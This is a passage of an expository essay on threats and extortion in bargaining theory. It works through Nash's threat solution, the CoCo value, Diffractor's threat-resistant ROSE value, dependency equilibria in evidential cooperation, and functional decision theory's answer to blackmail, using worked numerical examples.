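The arguments so far assume that nobody wants the harm for its own sake. Fearon makes the same assumption about war, which he calls inefficient unless states enjoy fighting. Suppose Alice would get satisfaction worth $2,000 from ruining Bob. Pressing the button would then be worth $1,500 to her after its cost, so her demand for money to refrain would no longer be a threat in the sense used here.

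Whether pressing the button is now efficient depends on whether Bob can pay her. If he can, both prefer that he pay her, say, $1,600 not to press it, so pressing is still inefficient. It would be efficient only if her satisfaction were worth at least $10,500, the $500 cost plus everything Bob has. If Bob can't pay or do anything else for her, pressing is efficient whenever her satisfaction is worth more than $500, because the only alternative is not pressing, which she likes less. Distant agents may often be unable to compensate each other, so outcomes that most of them regard as terrible could be efficient.

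The conjecture refers to the Pareto frontier of everyone's values, which makes it harder to show that a carried-out threat is inefficient. Suppose Alice gets no satisfaction from the harm, but Carol, who lives far away, would like Bob to be poor. Not pressing the button is then better for Alice and Bob but worse for Carol, so it is not a Pareto improvement over pressing it unless somebody compensates her. The more varied the values in a large universe, the more likely it is that some agent would welcome any given harm. Agents could still agree that the harm is wasteful if they ignored Carol's preference or gave it little weight, but that would depart from the Pareto criterion.

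Opposed values also limit what agents can gain by agreeing. If Alice wanted only for Bob's aims to fail, every improvement for one of them would be a loss for the other, every outcome would be on the frontier, and no agreement could benefit both. Overlapping values give agents more to gain by agreeing. Baumann points out that a threat against something widely valued is likely to hurt the threatener too, and may provoke retaliation from others who share the value. The argument that threats are wasteful therefore applies best to agents who are largely indifferent to each other's concerns, such as an Alice who has no wish to see Bob ruined but can ruin him for $500.

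### Before and after agents know their positions

Once Alice has the button and knows that Bob would pay, a rule against threats costs her $1,000. Agents might judge the same rule differently before they know who will have the button. Suppose each is equally likely to be the threatener. If every threat ends in payment, each expects $10,000 with or without the rule, so neither has a reason to prefer it. If threats end in harm with probability *q*, each expects to lose 5,250*q* dollars without the rule, or $525 at 10%, so both are better off with it.

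Risk aversion is another reason to prefer the rule. If the utility of money were its square root, an even chance of $11,000 or $9,000 would be worth about $9,975 for certain. Each agent would therefore give up about $25 to avoid threats, even if nobody carried one out.

The advantage disappears for agents who are confident that they will be the ones making threats. With *q* at 10%, an agent with linear utility prefers a world with threats if her chance of being the threatener is above about 69%. Baumann therefore limits the claim that agents have a common interest in making threats harder to cases where they are uncertain enough about which side they will be on. The claim may not hold for an agent who expects only to make threats. Even agents who would benefit may leave the work to others, because measures against extortion are a public good and benefit people whether or not they contribute.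 Those most vulnerable to threats have the most reason to contribute.

An agent's values affect how vulnerable she is to threats. An agent who wants to prevent suffering may know from the start that others could easily create it, whereas an agent whose aims are hard to obstruct may expect to make more threats than she receives. They can therefore disagree about a rule against threats before either learns whether she will be able to threaten the other. To remove this source of disagreement, one could ask what each would choose without knowing her own values. She would then have to weigh a loss by one set of values against a gain by another, which requires a common unit for comparing them.

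## How threats shift a bargain that stays efficient

An agreement can be Pareto efficient even if a threat shaped its terms. In Baumann's version of the button example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that ruins Bob at a cost to her of $500. Both prefer a wide range of settlements to Alice pressing the button. All of these settlements are efficient, so efficiency alone can't determine which one to choose. Under bargaining theory's best-known method for choosing, Alice can gain from having the button even if she never presses it.

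### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs that the players could reach by agreement and a disagreement point, the payoffs they receive if bargaining fails. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), proposed a rule for selecting the agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob would receive *a* and *b* under an agreement, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ without one. Among the agreements that leave neither of them worse off than the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximizes the product of their gains:

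(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀)

If both value money linearly and can pay each other, the product is largest when they share the gains equally. With *T* dollars to divide, Alice gets (*T* + *a*₀ − *b*₀)/2 and Bob gets the rest.

Treutlein lists a set of conditions that only this rule meets. The solution must be efficient and must leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point. It must not depend on how the players are numbered or on the scale of anyone's utility function. Removing agreements that the players would not have chosen anyway must not change their choice. Because scale doesn't matter, agents with different values can apply the rule without a common unit of utility. A model of haggling also supports the rule. If players take turns making offers, with a small chance at each step that talks break down, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as that chance approaches zero.

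Distant agents have to settle on one of many possible compromises without making offers. Treutlein suggests that a simple rule with plausible axioms could serve as a Schelling point. If Alice arrives at the rule by thinking about what fairness requires, similar agents elsewhere may do the same. He describes this as a judgment about psychological plausibility, not a game-theoretic result.

### Letting the players choose the disagreement point

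The rule takes the disagreement point as given, and in the button example the outcome depends heavily on it. If Alice would leave the button alone after a failed negotiation, the disagreement point is ($10,000, $10,000). They gain nothing by agreeing, and Bob pays nothing. If she would press it, the disagreement point is ($9,500, $0). They then gain $10,500 by agreeing and split it equally, so Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. Bob has paid her $4,750, the midpoint of the range of possible settlements.

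Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats by letting the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Each player first commits to an action to take if they fail to agree. The bargaining solution then determines the agreement from the payoffs those actions would produce. A threat point is a disagreement point from which neither player could get a better agreement by committing to a different action. Nash proved that his two-player game has exactly one threat point. Alice commits to pressing the button because this improves her agreement by $4,750.

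With linear money, each player's share depends on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a threat helps Alice whenever carrying it out would hurt Bob more than it hurts her. Threatening to press a button would still earn her $50 even if pressing it cost her $9,900. By Baumann's rules of thumb, that threat would not be worth making, because she would be risking $9,900 to gain $50. Nash's model contains no such risk, because its players always reach an agreement.

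Bob can shift the bargain in the same way. If he has the retaliatory button from Baumann's example, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, the disagreement point becomes ($7,500, −$1,000), and his payment falls from $4,750 to $4,250. The button would be worth $500 to him even if Alice had none, so a button he acquired for defense also works as a threat.

Nash derived his solution from axioms as well as from a model of negotiation. In addition to the conditions behind the bargaining solution, he required the following, as Treutlein reports:

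- Taking disagreement actions away from a player never increases the value of the game to that player.
- For each player, there is some way of restricting both players to a single disagreement action that does not increase the value of the game to that player.

These axioms allow only one answer in the button example. If pressing the button were Alice's only option without an agreement, she would get $14,750. By the first axiom, also having the option to leave it alone cannot reduce what she gets. Bob's only option without an agreement is to keep his money. He would get $5,250 if Alice could only press the button and $10,000 if she could only leave it alone. By the second axiom, he gets at least the smaller of these amounts in the full game. The two minimums, $14,750 and $5,250, add up to the full $20,000, so each player gets exactly the minimum.

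### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same division with a shorter argument. Their cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, applies to two players who can transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate, as with money that both value linearly. To calculate it, they split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same outcome. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between her own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's CoCo value is half the best joint payoff plus the most she can guarantee herself in the competitive part.

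Alice's half of the best joint payoff is $10,000. In the competitive part, she gets half of $9,500, or $4,750, by pressing the button, and nothing by leaving it alone. Her CoCo value is therefore $14,750, and Bob's is $10,000 minus $4,750, or $5,250. These values match Nash's threat solution because, when players share the gains equally, choosing a threat to improve the agreement means maximizing the difference in disagreement payoffs, which is what they do in the competitive part.

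Kalai and Kalai illustrate the value with two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they want 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Second seller at the airport | Second seller at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller at the airport** | $20, $40 | $40, $200 |
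| **First seller at the beach** | $100, $80 | $50, $100 |

The best joint payoff is $240, with the first seller at the airport and the second at the beach. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, which leaves the first seller $25 below their average payoff and the second $25 above it. Applying these differences to an equal split of the $240 gives a CoCo value of $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second, which they reach when the second pays the first $55.

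This bargain seems reasonable because, without an agreement, both sellers would go to the beach, which is more profitable for each whatever the other does. Alice, by contrast, would press the button only to gain leverage over Bob. The formula does not distinguish ordinary competition from extortion.

Switching to another standard bargaining rule would not help Bob. Kalai and Kalai note that the main solutions with variable threats, including those based on work by Nash, Raiffa and Selten, coincide for two players with transferable utility and full information. The later value defined in *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), which builds on Nash's idea, also agrees with CoCo for two players.

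### Why unused weapons earn a reward

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting others. If Alice acquires an option that she doesn't care about and that Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid, the value of her position rises by $500. With more than two players, the corresponding rule considers every way of dividing them into two opposing coalitions, so such an option can raise its owner's share at the expense of many others.

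The waste that the agreement avoids can therefore occur earlier, when agents acquire the means to threaten. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob has a button yet, and each can buy one like Alice's for $2,000. If only Alice buys one, she ends up with $12,750 and Bob with $5,250. If both do, the threats cancel out and each ends up with $8,000, compared with $10,000 if neither does. Each is better off buying a button whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A norm against acquiring such buttons would benefit both, as long as neither has one yet.

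Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom that Kalai and Kalai share with Nash: a player never loses by having more actions. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve, suggests that the axiom is wrong. A sensible opponent swerves if your car has no steering wheel through no fault of your own, but can insist that you do some of the swerving if you have one.

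The same objection applies to the derivation above. If Alice had no choice but to press the button unless Bob made a deal with her, he would have good reason to pay, just as he would pay to divert a flood. The axiom then requires him to pay even if Alice could leave the button alone, but an agent can agree to pay in the first case and refuse in the second.

A commenter on Diffractor's post defends the axiom's verdict on chicken by arguing that agents are free to choose their policies and can bind themselves without losing options. A driver who has a steering wheel can adopt the policy of going straight, and should do so if that policy earns more. But this argument applies to Bob as much as to Alice, since he can adopt a policy of never paying.

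### A bargain worse than no cooperation

Bob starts with $10,000 and has nothing to gain from dealing with Alice, so her threat unsurprisingly leaves him worse off. Treutlein gives an example in which both players could gain from cooperating, but the threat lowers one player's payoff by more than the whole gain from cooperation. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff comes first.

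| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

(Treutlein's text assigns the rows to player 2, but his Nash equilibrium requires player 1 to choose them.) Bottom is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best response to it is Middle, so the only Nash equilibrium gives (3, 3). Both players would prefer (4, 4), which is also the Nash bargaining solution if (3, 3) is the disagreement point.

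Player 2 can do better by committing to Right. When player 1 chooses Bottom, moving from Middle to Right lowers player 2's payoff by one unit and player 1's by six. The threat point is (−3, 2). Player 1 can't improve the agreement by committing to Top instead, because this would lower player 1's disagreement payoff to −4 and leave player 2's unchanged.

Treutlein gives the resulting solution as (5.5, 2.75), but these numbers are gains over the threat point of (−3, 2). In the table's payoffs, the solution is (2.5, 4.75). The players can reach this if player 1 chooses Top while player 2 chooses Left a quarter of the time and Middle otherwise. The result is on the Pareto frontier, but player 1 gets less than the 3 available without cooperation. Compared with (4, 4), player 2 gains 0.75 from the threat and player 1 loses 1.5.

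The players in this example do not transfer money, and the bargaining solution does not compare their units of utility. The problem can therefore arise for distant agents who can only choose how to act in their own regions, if one of them can harm something another values.

### Dependency equilibria

Player 1 might be expected to refuse such a bargain, since (3, 3) is available. Treutlein asks whether it could still be stable among agents who treat their own choices as evidence. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each action taken has the best conditional expected payoff. A player in a dependency equilibrium considers what the others would probably be doing if she were acting differently, whereas in a Nash equilibrium she considers changing her action while the others keep theirs.

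Suppose Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma that pays each of them $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. They believe that they will both defect with probability 1/*r* and otherwise both cooperate. Alice therefore expects $3 conditional on cooperating and $1 conditional on defecting. As *r* grows, the belief approaches certainty that both will cooperate, and cooperating remains the better choice. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. The small chance of defection is needed because a conditional expectation is undefined for an action with probability zero.

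Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if each player can be assigned a fallback action such that no player could do better than the outcome with her best response to the others' fallback actions. Each player can then believe that if she departs from the outcome, the others will take their fallback actions, so she expects to gain nothing by departing.

His Proposition 61 applies this condition to the threat-based bargain, with the threats as the fallback actions. Suppose some player had a response to the other players' threats that gave her more than the agreement does. She could then have committed to that response as her own disagreement action. Her agreement would have improved, because the bargaining solution never gives anyone less than the disagreement payoff. But the definition of a threat point rules this out. In the table above, player 1 can get at most −3 when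 player 2 chooses Right, which is less than 2.5. Player 2 can get at most 3 when player 1 chooses Bottom, which is less than 4.75.

The button example works in the same way. If Bob believes Alice presses the button whenever he does not pay, paying $4,750 leaves him with $5,250 instead of nothing. If Alice believes Bob pays only if she has a policy of pressing the button when he refuses, the policy leaves her with $14,750 instead of $10,000. Evidential reasoning therefore does not rule out extortion.

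By Treutlein's condition, any payment from nothing to $10,000 is part of some dependency equilibrium in this example, and so is the outcome in which Alice makes no threat. The condition therefore doesn't favor extortion. Treutlein claims only that his result gives the threat-based compromise some basic plausibility. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on their conditional beliefs, so we would also need to explain where those beliefs come from.

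It is doubtful that similarity between agents gives them the beliefs that extortion requires. In the usual argument for ECL, if Alice pursues only her own values, she expects to end up no worse off than if nobody had cooperated. But to give in to a threat, Bob must expect that if he refuses, another agent will harm him even though this makes her worse off too. His refusal may be evidence that agents like him also refuse, but it is not obviously evidence that any of them would carry out a threat. Bob would have a more direct reason to believe the threat if the threatener could predict his policy.

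### Treutlein's doubts about threats in ECL

Treutlein thinks threats are probably less relevant to ECL than to ordinary bargaining, though he leaves the question open. One reason is that a threat point assumes agents can commit to actions they would not otherwise want to take, such as pressing the button. Treutlein observes that humans often cannot make such commitments credible, which makes the threat point a poor model of bargaining between them. This objection is weaker for agents who can bind themselves or follow updateless policies.

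He also thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents refuse to give in to coercion. If so, Bob should not measure his gains from an agreement against what Alice has committed to do to him. But this assumption is close to what the conjecture about a no-threat norm is supposed to establish, so it cannot independently support the conjecture. Diffractor argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that an opponent chooses a harmful fallback only because she expects it to extract concessions, and would wish she had chosen another if negotiations sometimes failed. The commenter who defended going straight in chicken objects that Diffractor is evaluating the threat after it has failed, whereas an updateless agent evaluates the whole policy in advance. Alice's policy benefits her if Bob gives in often enough, even though carrying out the threat does not.

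Another reason is that agents in ECL don't communicate, so they make no explicit threats. But they don't bargain explicitly either, and Treutlein still uses bargaining theory to model how they might choose a compromise. He acknowledges that threats could matter for the same reason. An agent who works out what hypothetical negotiators would agree on also has to decide what those negotiators would do if they failed to agree.

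The natural alternative to the threat point is a Nash equilibrium. In Treutlein's model, if each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the regions, each agent pursues her own values in her own region at this equilibrium. With this disagreement point, Bob pays Alice nothing, and the players in the table settle on (4, 4). However, the same commenter points out that this disagreement point gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. If Alice came to enjoy Bob's ruin as much as an extra $2,000, she would press the button without an agreement. Her disagreement payoff would be $11,500, and the solution would give her $15,750. The commenter does not consider this a strong objection, since agents may also have reasons to misreport their preferences under the CoCo value.

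Another suggestion from the comments is to use what actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the disagreement point. This is hard to apply because nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent, and agents without contact could not observe one another's failures. Treutlein finds a separate problem with the Nash equilibrium, involving groups that leave the general compromise, and proposes another threat-free disagreement point. He also recommends further study of the ROSE value, a proposed bargaining solution in which agents gain nothing merely from having the power to destroy others' utility.

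## Bargaining rules that give threats no reward

Under the CoCo value and Nash's threat solution, Alice gains $4,750 from having the button. In 2022, Diffractor looked for a bargaining rule under which she would gain nothing from it. The first attempt, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, replaced the threat point with a correlated equilibrium, where players receive recommendations from a shared random signal and no player can gain by ignoring her own recommendation. Alice would not press the button in such an equilibrium, because pressing it costs her $500. But a game can have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor found no principled way to choose one.

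Fallbacks based on what the players would really do can also change sharply when payoffs change slightly. Suppose pressing the button earned Alice one cent instead of costing her $500. She would then press it if bargaining failed, so the disagreement point would move from ($10,000, $10,000) to ($10,000.01, $0). An equal split of the gains would leave her with about $15,000, so a one-cent profit from the button would be worth about $5,000 to her. Diffractor wanted a continuous rule, under which small changes in payoffs have only small effects on the result.

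Diffractor next proposed the ROSE value, which starts from a condition called threat-resistance. A solution is threat-resistant if every player's payoff stays the same when the players in any game are given buttons that destroy utility, their own or anyone else's, up to some limit. Pressing a button carries no penalty, and players can combine it with any other action. The condition must hold whatever the limits are. Diffractor explains that the limits can differ, so the condition covers games in which one player has a powerful button and the other a useless one. The CoCo value fails this test because having such a button raises its owner's payoff.

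### When one player acts and the other pays

In the simplest case, Alice chooses an action and Bob can only pay her. The ROSE value gives Alice the most she could get by acting purely for herself and gives Bob the rest of the highest total payoff. If *u* is Alice's payoff from an action and *v* is Bob's, Alice gets max *u* and Bob gets max(*u* + *v*) − max *u*.

With Baumann's numbers, Alice can get at most $10,000 on her own, by not pressing the button. The best joint payoff is $20,000, so each ends up with $10,000 and Bob pays nothing. If pressing the button earned Alice $10, she could get $10,010 on her own. Bob would then pay her $10 not to press it (strictly, $10.01, so that she prefers the deal).

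The table shows what Alice receives under three rules. In the last row, pressing the button is worth $1,500 to her because she enjoys Bob's ruin.

| | Equal split from a Nash equilibrium | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressing costs her $500** | $10,000 | $14,750 | $10,000 |
| **Pressing earns her $10** | $15,005 | $15,005 | $10,010 |
| **She enjoys Bob's ruin** | $15,750 | $15,750 | $11,500 |

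Alice would still gain by coming to want Bob ruined, but only $1,500, compared with $5,750 in the first column.

### Why five axioms allow only this rule

Diffractor proved that, when one player acts and the other pays, only the ROSE value satisfies the following five axioms:

- **Guaranteed payoffs:** no player gets less than she could secure on her own.
- **Redundancy:** adding an action that only duplicates existing actions, or a random mixture of them, changes nothing.
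- **Efficiency:** the players reach the best joint payoff.
- **Action monotonicity for the acting player:** she never loses by having more actions.
- **Threat-resistance:** free buttons that destroy utility change nothing.

In the version where pressing earns Alice $10, for example, the proof has to show that she must get $10,010 and Bob must get $9,990.

1. Start with a different game, in which Alice cannot press the button. She can either leave Bob's money alone or take a new action that gives her $10,010 and Bob $9,990. She can secure $10,010 by taking the new action. Bob can secure $9,990 by refusing to pay, since neither action leaves him with less. These amounts add up to the full $20,000, so the result must be exactly ($10,010, $9,990).
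2. Give Alice free buttons that destroy her own utility or Bob's. By threat-resistance, the result stays the same.
3. Give her back the original button, which would leave her with $10,010 and Bob with nothing. She could already produce this outcome by taking the new action and destroying Bob's $9,990. By redundancy, the result again stays the same.
4. Take away the new action and the free buttons, which leaves the original game. By monotonicity, losing these options can't raise Alice's payoff above $10,010. It can't fall below $10,010 either, because she can still press the original button. By efficiency, Bob gets the remaining $9,990.

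The proof is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks Bob should pay when Alice has a free button, because the threat-resistance axiom assumes he shouldn't. Diffractor defends the axiom on the grounds that responding to such buttons gives people an incentive to acquire them. This gives Bob a reason to want a reputation for ignoring them, but it doesn't show that agents with different values would all accept the axiom.

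### A threat or a fair price?

When pressing the button earns Alice $10, Bob pays to avoid harm she would inflict on him. Her demand is still an offer under the counterfactual test, because she would press the button anyway. One commenter on Diffractor's proposal defended the payment on similar grounds, arguing that someone who values an action at $10 should get $10 for giving it up.

In this simple case, the ROSE value always gives Alice what she would have if Bob could never pay. She therefore has no reason to acquire a button to get payments from him. If she spent $2,000 on one that costs $500 to press, she would lose the $2,000.

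However, the ROSE value does not depend on who owns what. Suppose Alice can take Bob's family photograph, which is worth $1,000 to him and $200 to her. Under the ROSE value, Bob pays her $200 to leave it with him, which many people would call a protection racket. If she could take $3,000 of his money without cost or risk, she would get it under the same rule. Agents can apply the ROSE value without first agreeing on property rights, but it gives them no protection against harm that is profitable in itself.

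### When both players can act

In a two-player game where both can act, suppose Alice commits to an action first. Her extractable surplus is the best joint payoff available given that action, minus the most that Bob could then get for himself. Let *A* be the largest surplus she can extract with any action, *B* the largest that Bob can extract if he goes first, and *T* the best joint payoff in the whole game. The ROSE values are:

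Alice: (*T* + *A* − *B*)/2

Bob: (*T* + *B* − *A*)/2

The formula is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide who goes first. If Alice does, she chooses an action and offers Bob just enough to make him respond in the way that is best for them jointly. This would give her *A*. Bob then offers to guarantee her that amount if they switch to the best outcome in the whole game, and he keeps the remaining *T* − *A*. If Bob goes first, he gets *B* and Alice gets *T* − *B*. Averaging the two cases gives the formula. ROSE stands for random-order surplus extraction.

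In the original example, Alice can extract $20,000 − $10,000 = $10,000 by not pressing the button, but only $9,500 by pressing it. Bob can also extract $10,000, so each ends up with $10,000. If pressing were free, Alice could extract $10,000 either way, because destroying Bob's money would reduce the joint payoff by as much as it reduced the amount she must offer him.

The player who goes second responds in his own interest and can't commit beforehand to punishing the first player's choice. If he could, the first player might commit to a response to the second player's policy, and so on. Diffractor thinks only the first level of this regress is free of extortion, so the ROSE value stops there.

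The second player also sees only the first player's probability of choosing each action. Diffractor illustrates why with a game in which Alice and Bob each say heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if they match and loses 1 to him if they don't, but she can also pass and win 0.5. If the second player could see the first player's actual choice, Alice would get 0.5 by going first and 1 by going second. Bob would lose 0.75 on average across the two orders, although he can limit his loss to 0.5 by choosing at random if Alice can't see his choice.

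### Why more options can make a player worse off

The proof for the simple case uses action monotonicity only for the player who acts. If action monotonicity held for both players, Alice's threat would work again. Suppose she can only press the button, while Bob has an action that gives her $14,750 and him $5,250 whatever she does. Only Bob has a choice, so the ROSE value gives him his maximum of $5,250 and gives Alice the other $14,750.

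If Alice is now also allowed to leave the button alone, then by monotonicity she must still get at least $14,750. If Bob then loses his special action, by monotonicity he can't benefit from the loss, so he still gets at most $5,250. This leaves the original game, in which the ROSE value is supposed to give each of them $10,000.

The formula avoids this result by breaking monotonicity at both steps. Alice's value falls from $14,750 to $12,375 when she gains the option of leaving the button alone, and Bob's rises from $7,625 to $10,000 when he loses his special action. This fits the idea that Bob should treat Alice differently when she has no choice about harming him. Having more actions would never hurt a player who was certain to go first, but under the ROSE value each player goes first only half the time.

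### Conditional threats

Threat-resistance covers only buttons that take the same amount from Bob whatever he does. In ordinary extortion, the harm is conditional: Alice presses the button if Bob doesn't pay. The formula gave Alice nothing for the button because it treated Bob's payments as side deals, not as actions that her decision to press it could depend on.

Suppose Bob can transfer $1,000 to Alice, and she can arm a device that destroys all his money unless he does. If she goes first and arms it, the most Bob can get is $9,000. The best joint payoff is still $20,000, so she can extract $11,000 instead of $10,000. Her ROSE value is $10,500, so she gains half of the transfer she demands. If she demanded nearly everything Bob has, she would end up with almost $15,000, slightly more than she gets from the ordinary button under the CoCo value.

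Diffractor, who pointed out the weakness, also noted that such threats are rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets from them, not how much they would hurt the target. If Bob would already rather make the transfer than lose his $10,000, a device that threatened a million dollars' worth of harm would earn Alice nothing more. If Bob had a similar device, the two would roughly cancel out. But these limits don't help a target who has a lot to hand over and no device of his own.

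Making the rule stricter could also eliminate ordinary profits. Another commenter objected with the example of a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The loaf is worth nothing to him on his own, so under the ROSE value the customer pays him one cent. The commenter suggested that they could make a deal before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, a customer who is sure to want the bread would agree to pay $1.01. One who has a 50% chance of wanting it could agree to pay $2.02 if she does. These deals cover the baker's costs but still leave him almost no profit.

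The answer changes if the baker can name a price as one of his actions. Suppose the loaf is worth $6 to the customer, and neither gets anything unless they agree on a price. The ROSE value then gives each $3. The baker earns more because he can now commit to withholding the bread unless she pays, just as Alice can commit to destroying Bob's money unless he pays. A rule that rewards the baker's commitment but not Alice's would need some way to distinguish them, such as an agreed default.

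Diffractor later mentioned a possible replacement for the ROSE value that was meant to withstand conditional threats, but found that it didn't. Diffractor then reported a different rule that provably does, though it still needed a lot of work. Diffractor's later posts, largely about updateless decision theory, do not present this rule.

### Several solutions to one game

Distant agents usually can't pay each other, so they need a version of the rule that works without money. Diffractor converts the players' utilities into an imaginary currency, using the rate at which one utility trades off against the other along the Pareto frontier. In a bargaining problem, each player's best outcome is the most she could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. A ROSE point is a point on the frontier where both players fall short of their best outcomes by the same amount,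 measured at the exchange rate for that point.

There can be more than one ROSE point. Suppose Alice and Bob have to agree on one of three projects, or on a lottery between them, and both get 0 if they fail. The projects have payoffs of (100, 0), (80, 80) and (0, 100), with Alice's listed first. At an exchange rate of one to one, (80, 80) is a ROSE point because each gets 20 less than their maximum of 100. A lottery with expected payoffs of (87.5, 50) is another. In that part of the frontier, one unit of Alice's utility trades for four of Bob's, so her shortfall of 12.5 counts the same as his shortfall of 50. By symmetry, (50, 87.5) is a third.

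None of these points depends on how badly a failed negotiation would hurt Bob. If it left him at −1,000 instead of 0, the Nash bargaining solution would move from (80, 80) to (100, 0), but the ROSE points would stay where they are. A better alternative for Bob would still matter, because if he could get 40 by walking away, the most Alice could demand would fall from 100 to 90.

Diffractor also observes that every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets her best outcome. Here the coin toss is worth 50 to each player. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) had used a similar coin toss as the fallback if the players fail to agree. A randomly chosen player then picks the bargain, subject to a restriction.

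Alice and Bob could still disagree about which ROSE point to choose, since Alice would prefer (87.5, 50) and Bob (50, 87.5). Diffractor suggests that they could settle this by applying the same rule again, with each player's payoff at their worst ROSE point as the new fallback. The payoff that each can count on then rises from 50 to about 69 in the next round and 76 in the one after. Diffractor expects the process to approach the frontier quickly in general but has not proved it. Another commenter worried that one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything over the last small difference. Agents who cannot communicate would also have to work through the whole process separately and reach the same answer.

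### Three or more players

With more than two players, the obvious approach is the Shapley value. Players join a group one at a time, and each receives what she adds to the group's value, averaged over all possible orders. To find the value of a group, one can treat it as a single player facing everyone else and apply the two-player formula.

This can give a player less than he could secure on his own. In an example adapted from Diffractor, a caretaker can spend $1 to stop a boiler from destroying a house. He loses nothing if it explodes, but the residents lose a great deal. He can guarantee himself $0 by doing nothing, so he should be paid at least the $1 he spends. Yet as the players join, hardly any group gains by adding him. If a group already contains some of the residents, the residents outside it have to cover his $1 while he is outside too, but the group has to cover it once he joins.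 With nine residents, his average contribution is −$0.80, so he would do better to do nothing and let the boiler explode.

Diffractor fixes this by ranking the players in a random order and letting each in turn extract surplus from those who come later. Each player receives the difference between what the players up to and including her can secure together and what those before her could secure. The average over all orders is still threat-resistant, and every player receives at least what she can guarantee herself. But the calculation is much more complicated, because a group's value no longer depends only on a contest between that group and everyone else. Diffractor has not proved that games without transferable utility always have such a solution, and the uniqueness proof for the simple case would need less obvious axioms to carry over.

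Research on the CoCo value has kept threats as a source of bargaining power. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the CoCo value to games that move through a series of states. Its three-player example shows that the power to steer a game toward valuable states can earn a player a larger share even if no smaller group has a threat over the game as a whole. In *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, ProgramCrafter (2024) sketched two variants of the ROSE value. One gives different weights to different sequences of moves, in which a player may move more than once, but ProgramCrafter did not find a natural choice of weights. The other assumes that every transfer loses some utility.

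### From a formula to behavior

The axioms describe a good division but don't explain why agents who pursue their own aims would arrive at it, which Diffractor lists as an open question. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) takes the opposite approach and treats offers of payment as moves players make before the main game. In one version of the model, players can reach any division of the best joint payoff in equilibrium, so strategic behavior alone doesn't select the ROSE value or any other fair split.

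Agents could still adopt the rule because they like its axioms, but they would all have to like the same axioms. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024), a survey of ways to calculate what a group is worth, warns that there may be little agreement in advance about which axioms to apply. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out that classic bargaining solutions require agents to coordinate on a notion of a fair deal. If Alice expects the $4,750 that the CoCo value would give her, and Bob follows the ROSE value and expects to pay nothing, neither formula can settle their disagreement, and Alice may press the button.

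## When refusing threats deters them

How Bob responds to threats can affect whether Alice makes one, even though bargaining rules may not settle what he owes her. In Baumann's version of the example, each has $10,000, and Alice demands $1,000 not to press a button that would ruin Bob and cost her $500. Suppose Bob decides only after she has committed to pressing it if he refuses. He pays, because he would keep $9,000 instead of losing everything. Alice makes the threat because she can foresee this. If she had expected him to refuse, she would not have threatened him, and he would have kept his $10,000.

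### Deciding before and after the threat

Yudkowsky and Soares examine a similar problem in *Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop it herself. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if the target would pay.

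A target who follows CDT or EDT pays the $1,000, because the program is already running and refusing would cost her $1,000,000. Before the blackmailer's letter arrived, she would have paid for a way to bind herself to refuse.

A target who follows FDT considers what would happen if her decision procedure, given the letter, produced "pay" or "refuse". If it produced "pay", the blackmailer would foresee this and start the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it produced "refuse", the blackmailer would foresee that and leave her alone. Her policy is therefore to refuse, even with the letter in her hand, because she doesn't treat its arrival as settled when she compares the two answers.

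The argument still works if the blackmailer makes mistakes, as long as they are rare. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a target who refuses loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 she demands. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so an FDT agent pays. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011%, but the break-even point is 0.1%.) The blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so starting the program is worthwhile for her only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment.

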